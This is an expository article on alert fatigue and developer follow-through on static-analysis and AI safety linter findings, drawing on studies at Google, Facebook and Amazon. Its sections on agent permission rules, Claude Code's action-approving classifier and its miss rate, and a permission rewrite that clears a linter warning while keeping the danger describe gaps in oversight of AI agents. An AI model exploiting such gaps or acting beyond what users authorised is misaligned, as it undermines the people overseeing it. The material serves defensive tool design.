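# Alert fatigue and whether developers act on AI safety linter findings

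## What a safety linter reports and what it means to act on it

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings among people who receive many of them, most of little use. It has affected hospital staff, plant operators and security teams for decades, and it now concerns software developers who work with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools. An agent's permissions, written instructions and add-ons can all be dangerous, so AI safety linters check them and report what looks wrong. A report only makes the agent safer if somebody reads it and then narrows a permission, removes an add-on or rewrites an instruction. Whether developers do this is a separate question from whether the finding is correct.

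### A rule and its finding

Static analysis checks code or configuration for problems without running it. A linter is a static analysis tool that reports each place where the code or configuration breaks one of a set of rules. Each item it reports is a finding, also called a warning or an alert.

Bandit, a security linter for Python, has a rule called *B105* that looks for hard-coded passwords. It searches for text typed directly into the code and assigned to, or compared with, a variable whose name suggests a password, such as one containing "password", "pwd", "secret" or "token". In the documentation's example, line 5 of a file reads `if password == "root":`, and Bandit reports a possible hard-coded password, gives the file and line number, and rates both the severity and its confidence as low. The low confidence is reasonable because a program that splits text into pieces might contain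 `if token == "("`, which fits the same pattern even though the bracket is not a password. According to the documentation, the rule "can be noisy and may generate false positives".

Other rules leave less room for doubt. Java programmers at Google use a function called `checkNotNull`, which takes a value and an error message and stops the program if the value is missing. If a programmer swaps the two, the function checks the message instead. The message is never missing, so the check always passes, even when the value is missing. A linter can spot the swap from the source code alone.

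An AI safety linter applies the same method to the files that set up an agent. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) ran one on public code repositories. Among other things, it checked skills (packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extend what an agent can do) and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol). One rule flags a server package with no fixed version, because a later installation may fetch different code. Another flags permissions, such as `Bash(python:*)`, that approve a broad class of commands in advance.

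That last setting, from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, will be the running example. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt asking the user to approve many commands before they run. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule removes the prompt for any command that fits a pattern. "Bash" is the tool that runs shell commands, and the `:*` at the end stands for any text. So the rule lets the agent run any Python program without asking, and a Python program can delete files, read stored credentials, send data over the internet or start other programs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists such rules among those "known to grant arbitrary code execution". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats them as essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and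 Team plans start by default in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user and Claude Code suspends such broad rules until the user switches to another mode.

A finding of this kind proves that the line is in the file, and the documentation establishes what the line permits. A scan of files cannot show whether an agent ever used the permission or whether anything bad followed, and Kapner and colleagues did not measure either. They also did not measure how many dangerous settings their rules miss.

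### From finding to outcome

Suppose a linter reports `Bash(python:*)` in a project's settings. For the finding to make anyone safer, a developer has to see it, understand it, believe it, judge it worth the effort, change the setting, and check that the change worked. Some findings are lost at every step. If four in five got through each step, about a quarter would get through all six.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a 2018 article by Google engineers, lists reasons developers ignore static analysis, and these reasons match the steps above fairly well. Few people see the findings of a tool that sits outside the normal workflow or takes too long to run. Some warnings are confusing, and developers distrust others because earlier ones were wrong. A warning may also describe a theoretical bug that never occurs in practice, or one that would take too much work or be too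 risky to fix, or it may give the developer no clear action to take.

It can be hard to tell from outside which step failed. One Google check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only the placeholder `%s` and the developer had used a different one. The complaints stopped once the team rewrote the message to explain this. Developers had disputed the finding because they didn't understand it, so a better detector would not have helped.

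Checking matters because a change can remove a linter's warning without removing the danger. A developer might replace the Python rule with `Bash(devbox run *)`, where devbox is a tool that runs commands inside a project's development environment. According to Anthropic's documentation, this pattern also approves `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder. A linter that has a rule for Python but none for devbox would then report no problems.

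A setting may stay unchanged after a finding for several reasons. The developer may have dismissed the finding, which means reading it and deciding against a change. That can be the right call, because an agent in a disposable container with no credentials and no network access can do little harm with Python. The developer may instead have suppressed the finding by adding a comment or setting that stops the tool from reporting it. The warning may then stay off even if someone later copies the same settings to a machine full of credentials. It is also possible that nobody read the report. The line in the file is the same in all three cases, so a researcher who has only the file can't determine which occurred. A dismissal with a reason attached is much more useful to the tool's maintainers. At Google, a click on "Not useful" files a bug with the team that owns the check.

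### What to count

A false positive is a finding that reports a problem where there is none, like the bracket above. The term is harder to apply to agent settings. In the container example, the rule matched correctly but there was nothing to fix. Google's engineers count an "effective false positive" whenever developers see a finding and take no positive action, whether or not the finding was correct.

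Precision is the share of findings that are real problems. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool reports, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't report. Precision is easier to measure because a reviewer can check a sample of findings. Measuring recall requires finding the problems that the tool missed.

The action rate, or fix rate, is the share of findings that lead someone to change something. It can be lower than precision, because developers leave some real problems alone, or higher, because they sometimes tidy up code after a mistaken warning. It also depends heavily on which findings are counted. If a tool reports 1,000 findings and developers open 100 and fix 60, the action rate is 6% of all findings but 60% of those opened. Someone trying to raise the rate would make quite different changes depending on which figure they used.

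"Acting" on a finding needs a definition. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied automated reminders to primary care clinicians. They counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or merely opened the suggested set of orders. A stricter definition would presumably have given a lower acceptance rate.

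### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

Precision also depends on how common the problem is, which the maker of a tool usually can't control. For example, a checker might examine 1,000,000 of an agent's actions as they happen, of which 100 are harmful. If it has 90% recall, it flags 90 of the harmful actions. If it also has a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is then 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%.

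A checker can therefore have a false-positive rate of 1% even when 99% of its alarms are false, because the first figure is a share of harmless actions and the second is a share of alarms. People often confuse the two. Better recall hardly improves precision, since even a checker that caught all 100 harmful actions would reach only 1.0%. Reducing the number of false alarms improves precision a great deal.

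| Checker | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Precision | Alarms per harmful action flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 90% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 90% recall, 0.009% false-positive rate | 90 | 90 | 50% | 2 |
| 83% recall, 0.4% false-positive rate (Anthropic's classifier) | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% | 49 |

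The bottom row uses error rates that Anthropic measured for the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The 2% is only an illustration, because 52 actions is a small sample and the rate of 100 harmful actions per million is assumed. Still, a checker with respectable error rates could easily raise 49 false alarms for each harmful action it stops. Anthropic can tolerate this because a false alarm in auto mode usually just makes the agent retry once, and no person has to read it.

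When a person has to read each alarm and spends two minutes on it, the checker in the top row creates about 336 hours of review per million actions, or 3.7 hours for each harmful action it flags. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the review time per flagged harmful action to about 24 minutes.

The argument dates back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 100 false alarms a day, precision would be around 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Axelsson's claim about how people would react was conjecture, drawn from studies of power stations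 and paper mills because nobody had yet run experiments on false alarms with computer security staff. The arithmetic has held up, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, still counts the base-rate problem as a primary driver of alert fatigue.

### Fading attention and reasonable discounting

People use "alert fatigue" to mean two things. One is attention that fades with repetition, so that the fortieth warning gets less attention than the first even if it is just as likely to be true. The other is a decision to discount a source that is usually wrong, which even a fully alert person can make. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) called the alerts in the hospital's records system ineffective and added, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no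 fatigue involved".

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found in the laboratory that people discounted alarms that were usually false. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The experimenters varied only how common faults were, so the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants ended up responding to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true.

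Participants in that experiment could not inspect the containers themselves. When most alarms are false and people have no other information, they make the most correct decisions by ignoring every alarm, which Manzey and colleagues call a "rational choice". Ignoring the alarms also left participants more time for their other task.

The students, however, gained two points for a correct response to the alarm system and lost two for a wrong one, so missing a faulty container lost them as many points as reworking a sound one. With agents, a deleted production database is far worse than two minutes spent on a check, and even at 0.9% precision a flagged action is about ninety times more likely to be harmful than an average one. Whether it is reasonable to ignore such an alarm depends on how much harm a miss would do and how long a check takes, as well as on precision.

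Fading attention is harder to isolate. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, paid testers on a coding task each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fading attention probably explains some of the decline, but testers may also have reasonably expected the next request to be ordinary because all the earlier ones had been.

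Ancker and colleagues tried to separate fading attention from the discounting of uninformative alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians. If attention fades with exposure, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Only one of six new reminders followed this pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and late in the season many patients have already had the injection. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in acceptance, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats for the same patient with a 10% drop. The researchers treated repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. Six reminders are not many, and clinicians who typically received more than 4,000 a year may already have been paying little attention. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about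 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Fading does happen, but on present evidence discounting looks like the bigger part of the problem.

Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015), in *Alarm system management*, reached a similar view from the literature on clinical alarms. Researchers most often linked response to the share of alarms that convey both a real event and how hazardous it is, which ranged from 1% to 20% across healthcare. The review found no support for the idea that the total number of alarms directly affects response, which conflicts somewhat with the 30% drop per extra reminder. Reliability does not always matter either. In one of the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds whether they were mostly right or mostly wrong.

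Fading attention and learned distrust need different remedies. If attention is fading, a team can retire old warnings or change how they look. That does little for a developer who has correctly learned that a linter is usually wrong, and who needs either a more precise linter or an easy way to check its warnings. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, which took some time, and they became far less likely to ignore alarms. This held even when checking took more effort, although the workload from other tasks still affected how they responded.

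## Google, Facebook and Amazon: when company developers fix what an analyser finds

Google, Facebook and Amazon have all published accounts of how often their developers fix what static analysis finds. Most of the figures date from when people still wrote nearly all the code. The companies also had advantages that many users of an AI safety linter lack. Their developers shared the same tools, and a colleague had to review each change before it entered the company's code. Even so, Google needed several attempts before many developers acted on the findings.

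### FindBugs at Google

FindBugs searches compiled Java programs for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. From 2006, Google tried to get its developers to use it, through a small team called BugBot that worked with one of the tool's creators, William Pugh of the University of Maryland. At first, FindBugs ran every night over all of Google's code and the results went onto a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the dashboard was outside their usual workflow, and having to tell new warnings from old ones was distracting.

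BugBot then sorted each night's new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a company-wide "Fixit" week devoted to the 9,473 FindBugs warnings. The engineers reviewed 3,954 of them (42%) and filed bug reports for 1,746 of those. They fixed only 640, which was 16% of the warnings they reviewed and about 7% of the total.

False alarms were not the main reason. Pugh (2012), in *effective findbugs*, counted about 8,000 individual reviews, often several for the same warning, and more than 81% of them rated the issue as one that Google must or should fix. These were real coding errors, but in Pugh's words the "mistakes found weren't causing problems in production". Pugh argued against trying to fix everything, because engineers have limited time and fixing harmless bugs takes it away from other work.

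Bugs in running code are often harmless because testing, review and everyday use have already exposed many of the harmful ones. Google's engineers call this the "survivor effect". They surveyed developers who had hit an error while compiling code, and others who had received a patch for the same problem in code already checked in. Developers considered 74% of the errors caught during compiling to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in checked-in code. Fixing old code is also risky. In a book chapter on static analysis, Google gives the example of a developer who sees a warning about code that nothing calls and removes the warning by adding a call, which may cause untested code to run.

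BugBot also had FindBugs post comments on proposed changes during code review. This overlapped with the other efforts, as *Using FindBugs On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007) discussed it two years before the Fixit. Developers could suppress false positives and filter the comments by how confident FindBugs was. Google dropped the arrangement in 2011, when it replaced its code review tool. By then, developers had lost confidence in FindBugs because of effective false positives. The personal filters had also caused problems, because people working on the same code saw different warnings. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line in 2014, and 20 of them did so just once.

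### Errors that stop the build

Google's C++ compiler team found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it began adding new checks as errors, which stop the build until someone fixes the code. Google then built Error Prone, which does the same for Java. Its first check caught the swapped `checkNotNull` arguments described earlier.

A build error interrupts every developer who triggers it, so Google sets strict conditions for the checks that raise one. Developers must be able to understand the problem and fix it easily, ideally by accepting a fix the tool suggests. The check must concern correctness, not style, and have no effective false positives, meaning it never stops the build for correct code.

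Switching on a new error would break every project that already contained the mistake, so Google's engineers clean up first:

1. They run the check over the whole codebase, and it generates a repair for each violation.
2. A tool called Rosie splits the repairs into small changes that each affect one project, tests them, and sends them to the teams that own the code.
3. The teams review and approve the changes.
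4. Once no violations remain, the engineers turn on the error, and nobody can add a new violation without breaking the build.

For one check, which caught a calculation that had silently stopped having any effect, they fixed 31 existing cases this way.

These were old bugs in working code, like the ones engineers mostly left alone in 2009. This time all of them got fixed, because the people who wrote the check also wrote the repairs, and the code's owners only had to approve them. Among developers who had received such a repair and answered a survey, 57% were happy to have it, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative.

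The makers of AI safety linters can copy only part of this. They can supply a fix with each finding, but they usually can't send changes to every project that uses their tool and wait for all the owners to approve them. Many of their rules also wouldn't meet Google's conditions for an error. `Bash(python:*)` is a reasonable setting in a disposable container with no credentials, so a check that stopped the build there would produce an effective false positive.

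### Comments in code review

Google's Tricorder platform shows less certain findings as comments in code review. Authors expect to change their code at that stage, and a reviewer can see whether they ignored a finding. Most analysers comment only on lines the author has just changed, so developers rarely see a backlog of old problems.

A check in Tricorder may have up to 10% effective false positives. According to a footnote in Google's 2018 article, its first author chose this limit "somewhat arbitrarily", although it matches the cutoff at other companies and developers seem satisfied with it.

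Google enforces the limit by counting clicks. Each comment has a "Not useful" button, and reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with the finding. If the comment includes a repair, the author can apply it with a click. In January 2018, Tricorder analysed about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 repairs, and people clicked "Not useful" 250 times.

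Sadowski and colleagues defined an analyser's not-useful rate as

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" clicks + "Please fix" clicks + repairs applied)

In 2015, an analyser whose rate reached 10% went on probation, and its author had to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team could switch it off immediately. The 2018 counts give a rate of about 3% for Tricorder as a whole, or just under 5% if applied repairs are left out. Google's book chapter puts Tricorder's overall effective false-positive rate at just below 5%, so the chapter's figure may well come from clicks.

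If so, it doesn't measure what its name suggests. A comment that a developer reads and ignores is an effective false positive, but it produces no click. Suppose developers see 100 findings, and reviewers click "Please fix" on 19, someone clicks "Not useful" on one, and the other 80 get no click. The not-useful rate is 5%, or one of the 20 clicks. The effective false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1%, if developers fixed all 80, to 81%, if they ignored them all.

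In 2015, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day and received 716 clicks on "Please fix" and 48 on "Not useful", together less than 1% of findings. Most of the remaining findings never appeared in a review because they concerned unchanged lines, and Google could not measure how many findings developers saw. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledged that developers may ignore a finding without clicking. They also noted that clicks undercount fixes, since many developers fix problems before a reviewer sees them or in their own editor.

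A low not-useful rate therefore shows that few people objected strongly enough to click. Sadowski and colleagues treat the rate as a signal of "developer annoyance", and it works well as one. In 2014, an analyser that checks Java documentation developed a bug, and "Not useful" clicks rose sharply. The analyser's developer used the click logs and bug reports to trace the fault, and released a fix about nine weeks later.

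Counting violations in the code gives better evidence that developers acted, because it doesn't depend on anyone clicking a button. After Tricorder began flagging a redundant call in C++ programs, the number of such calls in Google's codebase fell sharply. Developers had fixed old cases and stopped adding new ones. For some checks with more complicated repairs, the number stopped growing but didn't fall. There was no comparison group, so other causes are possible.

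Teams also have to read complaints, since counting them doesn't show whether the tool or its wording is at fault. Developers disputed the text-formatting check until the team reworded its message. Similarly, misread messages accounted for 75% of the bug reports that one analyser received through Tricorder.

In the early days of Google's Tricorder, developers could hide the results of particular analysers or raise the confidence level at which comments appeared. They hid bad results for themselves, so the people who could fix the linters never heard about them. When Google removed these settings, developers immediately complained about annoying results. The complaints led the team to discover that the C++ linter had been checking Objective-C files and producing useless results, and that the HTML linter was rarely helpful, so they switched the HTML linter off. Google now allows these settings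 only for whole projects.

### The same analyser in two places at Facebook

Facebook's Infer looks for crashes and other errors by following a program through many functions and files. At first, it ran nightly on the company's whole Android codebase. The Infer team reviewed the resulting list and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) gives the fix rate as "near zero" in one place and 0% in another, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the findings were false positives. The fix rate rose to over 70% after the team had Infer comment on changes during code review.

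One reason Facebook's developers gave is that a finding on a list makes them stop what they are doing and recall how other code works, whereas in code review they are already thinking about the relevant code. The other is that a finding on a list may reach the wrong person, for instance because whoever caused the problem has left the company.

The two figures are hard to compare directly. The first is based on at most 30 issues, which the team picked by hand. The bugs also differed, because the nightly list covered everything in the code, while in code review Infer normally reports only problems that the change introduces. Because of the survivor effect, old bugs are less worth fixing wherever they are reported, so timing can't explain the whole difference. Timing probably still matters a lot, since the developers themselves blamed the interruption. Facebook also counts a finding as acted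 on when an update to the change makes the report disappear, even though the problem may remain.

Fix rates also varied with the type of problem. Developers fixed about 50% of Infer's concurrency findings, which concern parts of a program interfering with each other when they run at the same time. Developers said they valued these reports anyway, because such errors are hard to track down by other means.

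Lists can work for people whose job is to read them. Zoncolan, another Facebook analyser, looks for security and privacy flaws, and Facebook routes its findings by reliability. The most reliable kinds appear as comments on the developer's change. Less certain ones go to a security engineer on call, and the rest go onto a list that security engineers search during their reviews. Developers or security engineers acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's findings. This figure is not directly comparable with Infer's 70%, because for findings on the list "action" can mean that a security engineer created a task for a product team. Over six months, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe issues during code review and detected another 122 through the list.

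Problems found early are also quicker to fix. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), engineers can fix a defect in minutes if they learn of it while writing the code, and in hours if they learn of it during review. Once the defect has reached users, a fix can take days.

### Amazon's case against the fix rate

Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, agree that a very low fix rate helps to identify bad rules, but argue that the measure can mislead because it favours rules whose findings are easy to fix. Removing a hard-coded password is fairly simple, and there is almost never a good reason to keep one. Replacing a weak encryption algorithm is harder, because any program that exchanges data with the one being fixed has to switch too, and another team may own it. A developer might leave the current project alone and choose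 a strong algorithm for the next one, in which case the warning would have been useful but would still count as a failure in the fix rate.

Luo and colleagues propose measuring how often developers comply with a rule before the tool warns them. They call each such case a true negative, meaning a change that involves the kind of code the rule covers but doesn't trigger the rule. To test the idea, they took five new rules in CodeGuru Reviewer, Amazon's code review tool, and followed developers for up to 12 months after their first finding under each rule.

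One of the rules requires Java programs to close certain file streams after use, because too many open ones can crash a program. Of the 246 developers who received a finding, 142 (58%) fixed it during that review. Later, 62 of the 246 worked on this kind of code again. Of these, 48 (77%) followed the rule without a reminder, four got another finding and fixed it, and ten got another finding and left it. The fix rate for second findings was therefore 29% (4 of 14), half the first rate. Judged by fix rate alone, the rule would seem to be getting worse, even though most of the returning developers had nothing to fix.

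Luo and colleagues also measured what share of developers with at least three relevant reviews left the problem in place in at least half of the reviews after the first. The last column of the table gives this share.

| What the rule requires | Developers with a finding | Findings | Positive and negative comments | Repeat developers who often left the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close file streams | 246 | 1,106 | 226 and 40 | 19% |
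| Handle failures in grouped database operations | 509 | 1,852 | 198 and 65 | 28% |
| State which types of web request a function accepts | 317 | 1,067 | 113 and 12 | 38% |
| Handle failures in grouped message-queue operations | 252 | 899 | 115 and 25 | 46% |
| Name the expected owner of a storage location | 1,192 | 5,086 | 401 and 246 | 81% |

Ranking the rules by number of findings would put the storage rule first, although it did worst on the measure in the last column. Developers' comments are also an unreliable guide, since the database and message-queue rules received similar feedback but developers were much more likely to adopt the database rule. Luo and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a rule soon start to comply with it and stop getting findings to comment on, so the remaining comments increasingly come from people who disagree. Fix rates fall for the same reason, and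 for all five rules they settled at around 20%.

The weak point in this argument is that developers entered the experiment when they broke a rule. Someone who nearly always closes file streams but forgot once will probably close them next time, with or without a warning. To separate learning from habit, the researchers would have needed a group who broke the rule and got no warning. They describe the work as an experiment whose results are not meant to be statistically significant, and few developers returned to the same kind of code often. They also doubt that the measure suits mistakes such as dividing by zero, which developers already know to avoid.

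Despite these limits, the measure would be worth trying on agent settings. A fix rate would not capture what a developer learned from a warning if they left `Bash(python:*)` in an old project but wrote narrower permissions from then on.

### Code review with AI agents

Code review is still where many findings reach developers. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, linting takes place inside the code review tool, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). Google has added AI-written comments, and *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of developers were using them every day.

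But reviewers now have far more code to get through. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change submitted by a person at Meta roughly doubled in size within a year. They also report that changes per developer rose by 51%, and attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. Reviewers are getting to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours.

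Meta has responded by automating both fixes and code review. An AI agent called RACER carries out routine jobs, including fixes for linter findings, and tries again if static analysis reports an error. About 3,000 of its changes enter Meta's code each week, 59% of them without revisions by a person. A separate system, RADAR, reviews changes that look low-risk and can approve some without a human reviewer. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and over 331,000 of those have gone into the code. They caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Because RADAR handles only changes that already look safe, the comparison can't show that it reviews as well as a person.

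Google's system relied on human reviewers to enforce linter comments. In 2018, a reviewer clicked "Please fix" and typically withheld approval until the author had dealt with every comment. If no person reviews a change, the comments can only have the same effect if the agent acts on them or the system blocks the change.

Google's newest figures concern failing tests rather than linter findings, but they include how many suggested repairs developers opened and how many they applied. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, an AI agent that writes a repair when a developer's change fails a test. FlowAgent posted repairs on 295,508 changes. Developers previewed a repair on 65,069 of these and applied one on 28,554, which is 44% of the changes where they previewed a repair and just under 10% of all the changes that had one.

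Repair quality is only part of the explanation. In an earlier trial, three experienced developers judged 131 of 195 FlowAgent repairs (67%) to be correct. But developers didn't open most of the posted repairs, and some had probably already begun their own. Half of Google's developers produce a new version of their change within about 27 minutes of a test failure, and a quarter within seven, while FlowAgent typically needs about ten minutes. A developer who ignores the suggestion may still fix the test by hand, so the 10% measures how often developers act on suggested repairs, not on failures in general.

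## Surveys and open-source records: which warnings are ignored, fixed or switched off

Google, Facebook and Amazon can log what their developers do with each finding. To study other developers, researchers either survey them or search the public change histories of open-source projects. In surveys, developers complain most about false positives, but the project histories show that they usually switch warnings off for other reasons.

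### What developers say

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen worked at a large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. Most also used a static analysis tool during the interview and talked through what they were doing.

All 20 developers interviewed thought that static analysis was worthwhile, but most had problems with the tools' output, with customizing the tools, and with fitting them into their work. All but one had trouble understanding the results. One developer, who found sifting through warnings arduous, said, "I just look at it I'm like ehhh forget this". Another, warned about how a program raised an error, wanted to know why this was bad and what to do instead. Interviews like these can identify reasons, but 20 people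 are too few to show how common each reason is.

*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) combined interviews, surveys and defect data at Microsoft. According to the summary in Wienczkowski's *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), developers cared more about low noise, findings they could act on and a good fit with their existing work than about detection power. They were willing to let a tool miss some bugs if it produced far fewer false positives.

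Nguyen Quang Do and colleagues studied 87 developers and 17 analysis tools at Software AG, a German software company. To save time, 44% of the participants marked warnings as false positives based on their type alone. Some ignored or suppressed warnings whose descriptions they didn't understand. Time pressure influenced their behaviour more than anything else, and most used the tools in spare moments, such as between meetings.

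Dismissing warnings by type, without checking each one, can be sensible when a rule is usually wrong. But a tool's maintainer may then mistake the dismissals for confirmed false positives, when they only reflect developers' opinions of the rule.

Coverity, which sells a static analyser, saw this happen among its customers. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), Bessey, Block and colleagues wrote that false-positive rates above 30% easily cause problems. People start to ignore the tool and label complicated real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. Real errors could start the same cycle if users didn't understand them. Google's developers similarly disputed a correct check until the team reworded its message.

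False positives also rank first in Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold's *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2024), a review of 89 papers. More than two-thirds of the papers mentioned them, nearly twice as many as mentioned the second most common complaint, poorly presented output. Slow setup and the manual effort of fixing problems came next. But the review counted papers rather than developers, and didn't measure how serious each problem was. Researchers in this field often cite the same few older studies, including the one by Johnson and colleagues, so the ranking probably partly reflects repetition.

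### Where the limits of 10% and 20% come from

Sources give different figures for how many false positives developers will tolerate. In this literature, the false-positive rate usually means the share of findings that are wrong, so a rate of 20% corresponds to a precision of 80%. Google set a 10% limit for comments in code review. Bessey and colleagues aimed for less than 20% in Coverity's established checks. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) repeat a claim from earlier work that most developers expect a rate below 15–20%.

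Google chose its limit "somewhat arbitrarily", Coverity based its limit on experience with customers, and the last figure describes what developers say they expect. None of these figures comes from an experiment in which similar developers used the same tool at different levels of noise.

Later writers can also overstate what such figures show. Google used a 10% false-positive rate as its threshold for putting an analyser on probation, and did not establish that developers stop paying attention at that point. Wienczkowski, however, cites the 2015 paper on the Tricorder analysis platform and writes that developers at Google routinely dismissed or disabled analysers with false-positive rates above roughly 10%.

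Other evidence doesn't suggest a sharp cutoff either. The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment responded to nearly all alarms even when 30% were false. Facebook's developers, however, fixed almost nothing from Infer's nightly list, even though the team believed that less than 20% of it was false positives.

Some developers tolerate many more false positives. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalled being taught as a graduate student that nobody would use a tool with a high false-positive rate. By 2017, some communities of developers accepted high rates, at least in some domains, because the tools caught bugs that people missed. The limits of 10% and 20% are best read as rules of thumb for tools that interrupt ordinary development work.

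### Warnings that developers switch off

A suppression is better evidence of a developer's decision than an unfixed warning, because somebody had to write it. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues searched 46 popular Python projects that use the linter Pylint and found 7,357 suppressions, or about one for every six files. One project, Salt, accounted for 3,200 of them, while 14 projects had none.

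Developers switch off more warnings than Hu and colleagues counted. The count leaves out warnings filtered through configuration files, which 26 of the 46 projects also use and which can turn off a whole category at once. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 46% of developers said they suppress warnings.

More than a third of the suppressions concerned coding conventions, such as naming. Only 39 (0.5%) concerned security vulnerabilities, so this is mainly a record of how people treat minor warnings.

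Hu and colleagues studied why developers suppress warnings by reading the history of ten of the Python projects and writing to 35 developers, 11 of whom replied. They added reports from student teams that had built Android apps for a university course. The students had to fix every warning except the "truly unuseful" ones and justify any they left. The published totals combine the two groups, which gave quite different reasons.

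| Reason for not fixing the warning | Python projects | Student projects | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool was wrong | 63 (31%) | 95 (38%) | 158 (34%) |
| The developer agreed with the warning but chose not to fix it | 100 (49%) | 23 (9%) | 123 (27%) |
| The tool had unsuitable settings | 0 | 97 (38%) | 97 (21%) |
| The message was misleading | 12 (6%) | 19 (8%) | 31 (7%) |
| The problem was in someone else's code | 9 (4%) | 19 (8%) | 28 (6%) |
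| Unknown | 22 (11%) | 0 | 22 (5%) |

In about half the cases from the Python projects, developers agreed that the warning was correct but left the code alone, usually because they preferred their own coding conventions. In 26 cases the fix would have taken a lot of work for little benefit, such as writing documentation for 21 functions that the developers thought were already clear enough. The students were less free to ignore warnings because their work was graded. Many of their warnings came from overly strict default settings, which a project can correct once for everyone.

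A more precise linter would therefore have prevented only about a third of these suppressions. Better defaults and clearer messages would have prevented some of the others. In the remaining cases, developers disagreed with the tool's makers about what was worth fixing.

Suppressions tend to accumulate. The Buildbot project began with none and had 157 by the latest version Hu and colleagues examined. The number often jumps when a team sets out to clean up its warnings, because developers fix what they can and suppress the rest. Developers of the DVC project added 55 in one such change. Developers remove many suppressions within a year, but some last much longer. One project still had suppressions from April 2015 in August 2023, after eight years of active development.

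In the ten projects, 952 of the 1,873 suppressions (51%) no longer suppressed anything. Sometimes a developer had fixed the problem and left the comment behind. In 99 cases Pylint's makers had renamed the rule that the comment named. These leftovers are mostly clutter, but a suppression can also hide warnings that its author never saw, and Hu and colleagues found 59 that probably had. One, at the top of a test file, originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person whose change triggered the new warnings was not the one who had added the suppression.

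The same could easily happen with agent settings. A developer might turn off a linter's broad-permission rule for a whole settings file because `Bash(python:*)` is harmless in a container. If a colleague later adds a second broad permission to that file, the linter won't report it.

### Warnings that stay in the code

Suppressions show only which warnings developers silenced. To study the rest, researchers run a static analysis tool on successive versions of a project and see which warnings disappear. They call a warning "actionable" if it disappears and "non-actionable", or sometimes a false alarm, if it stays.

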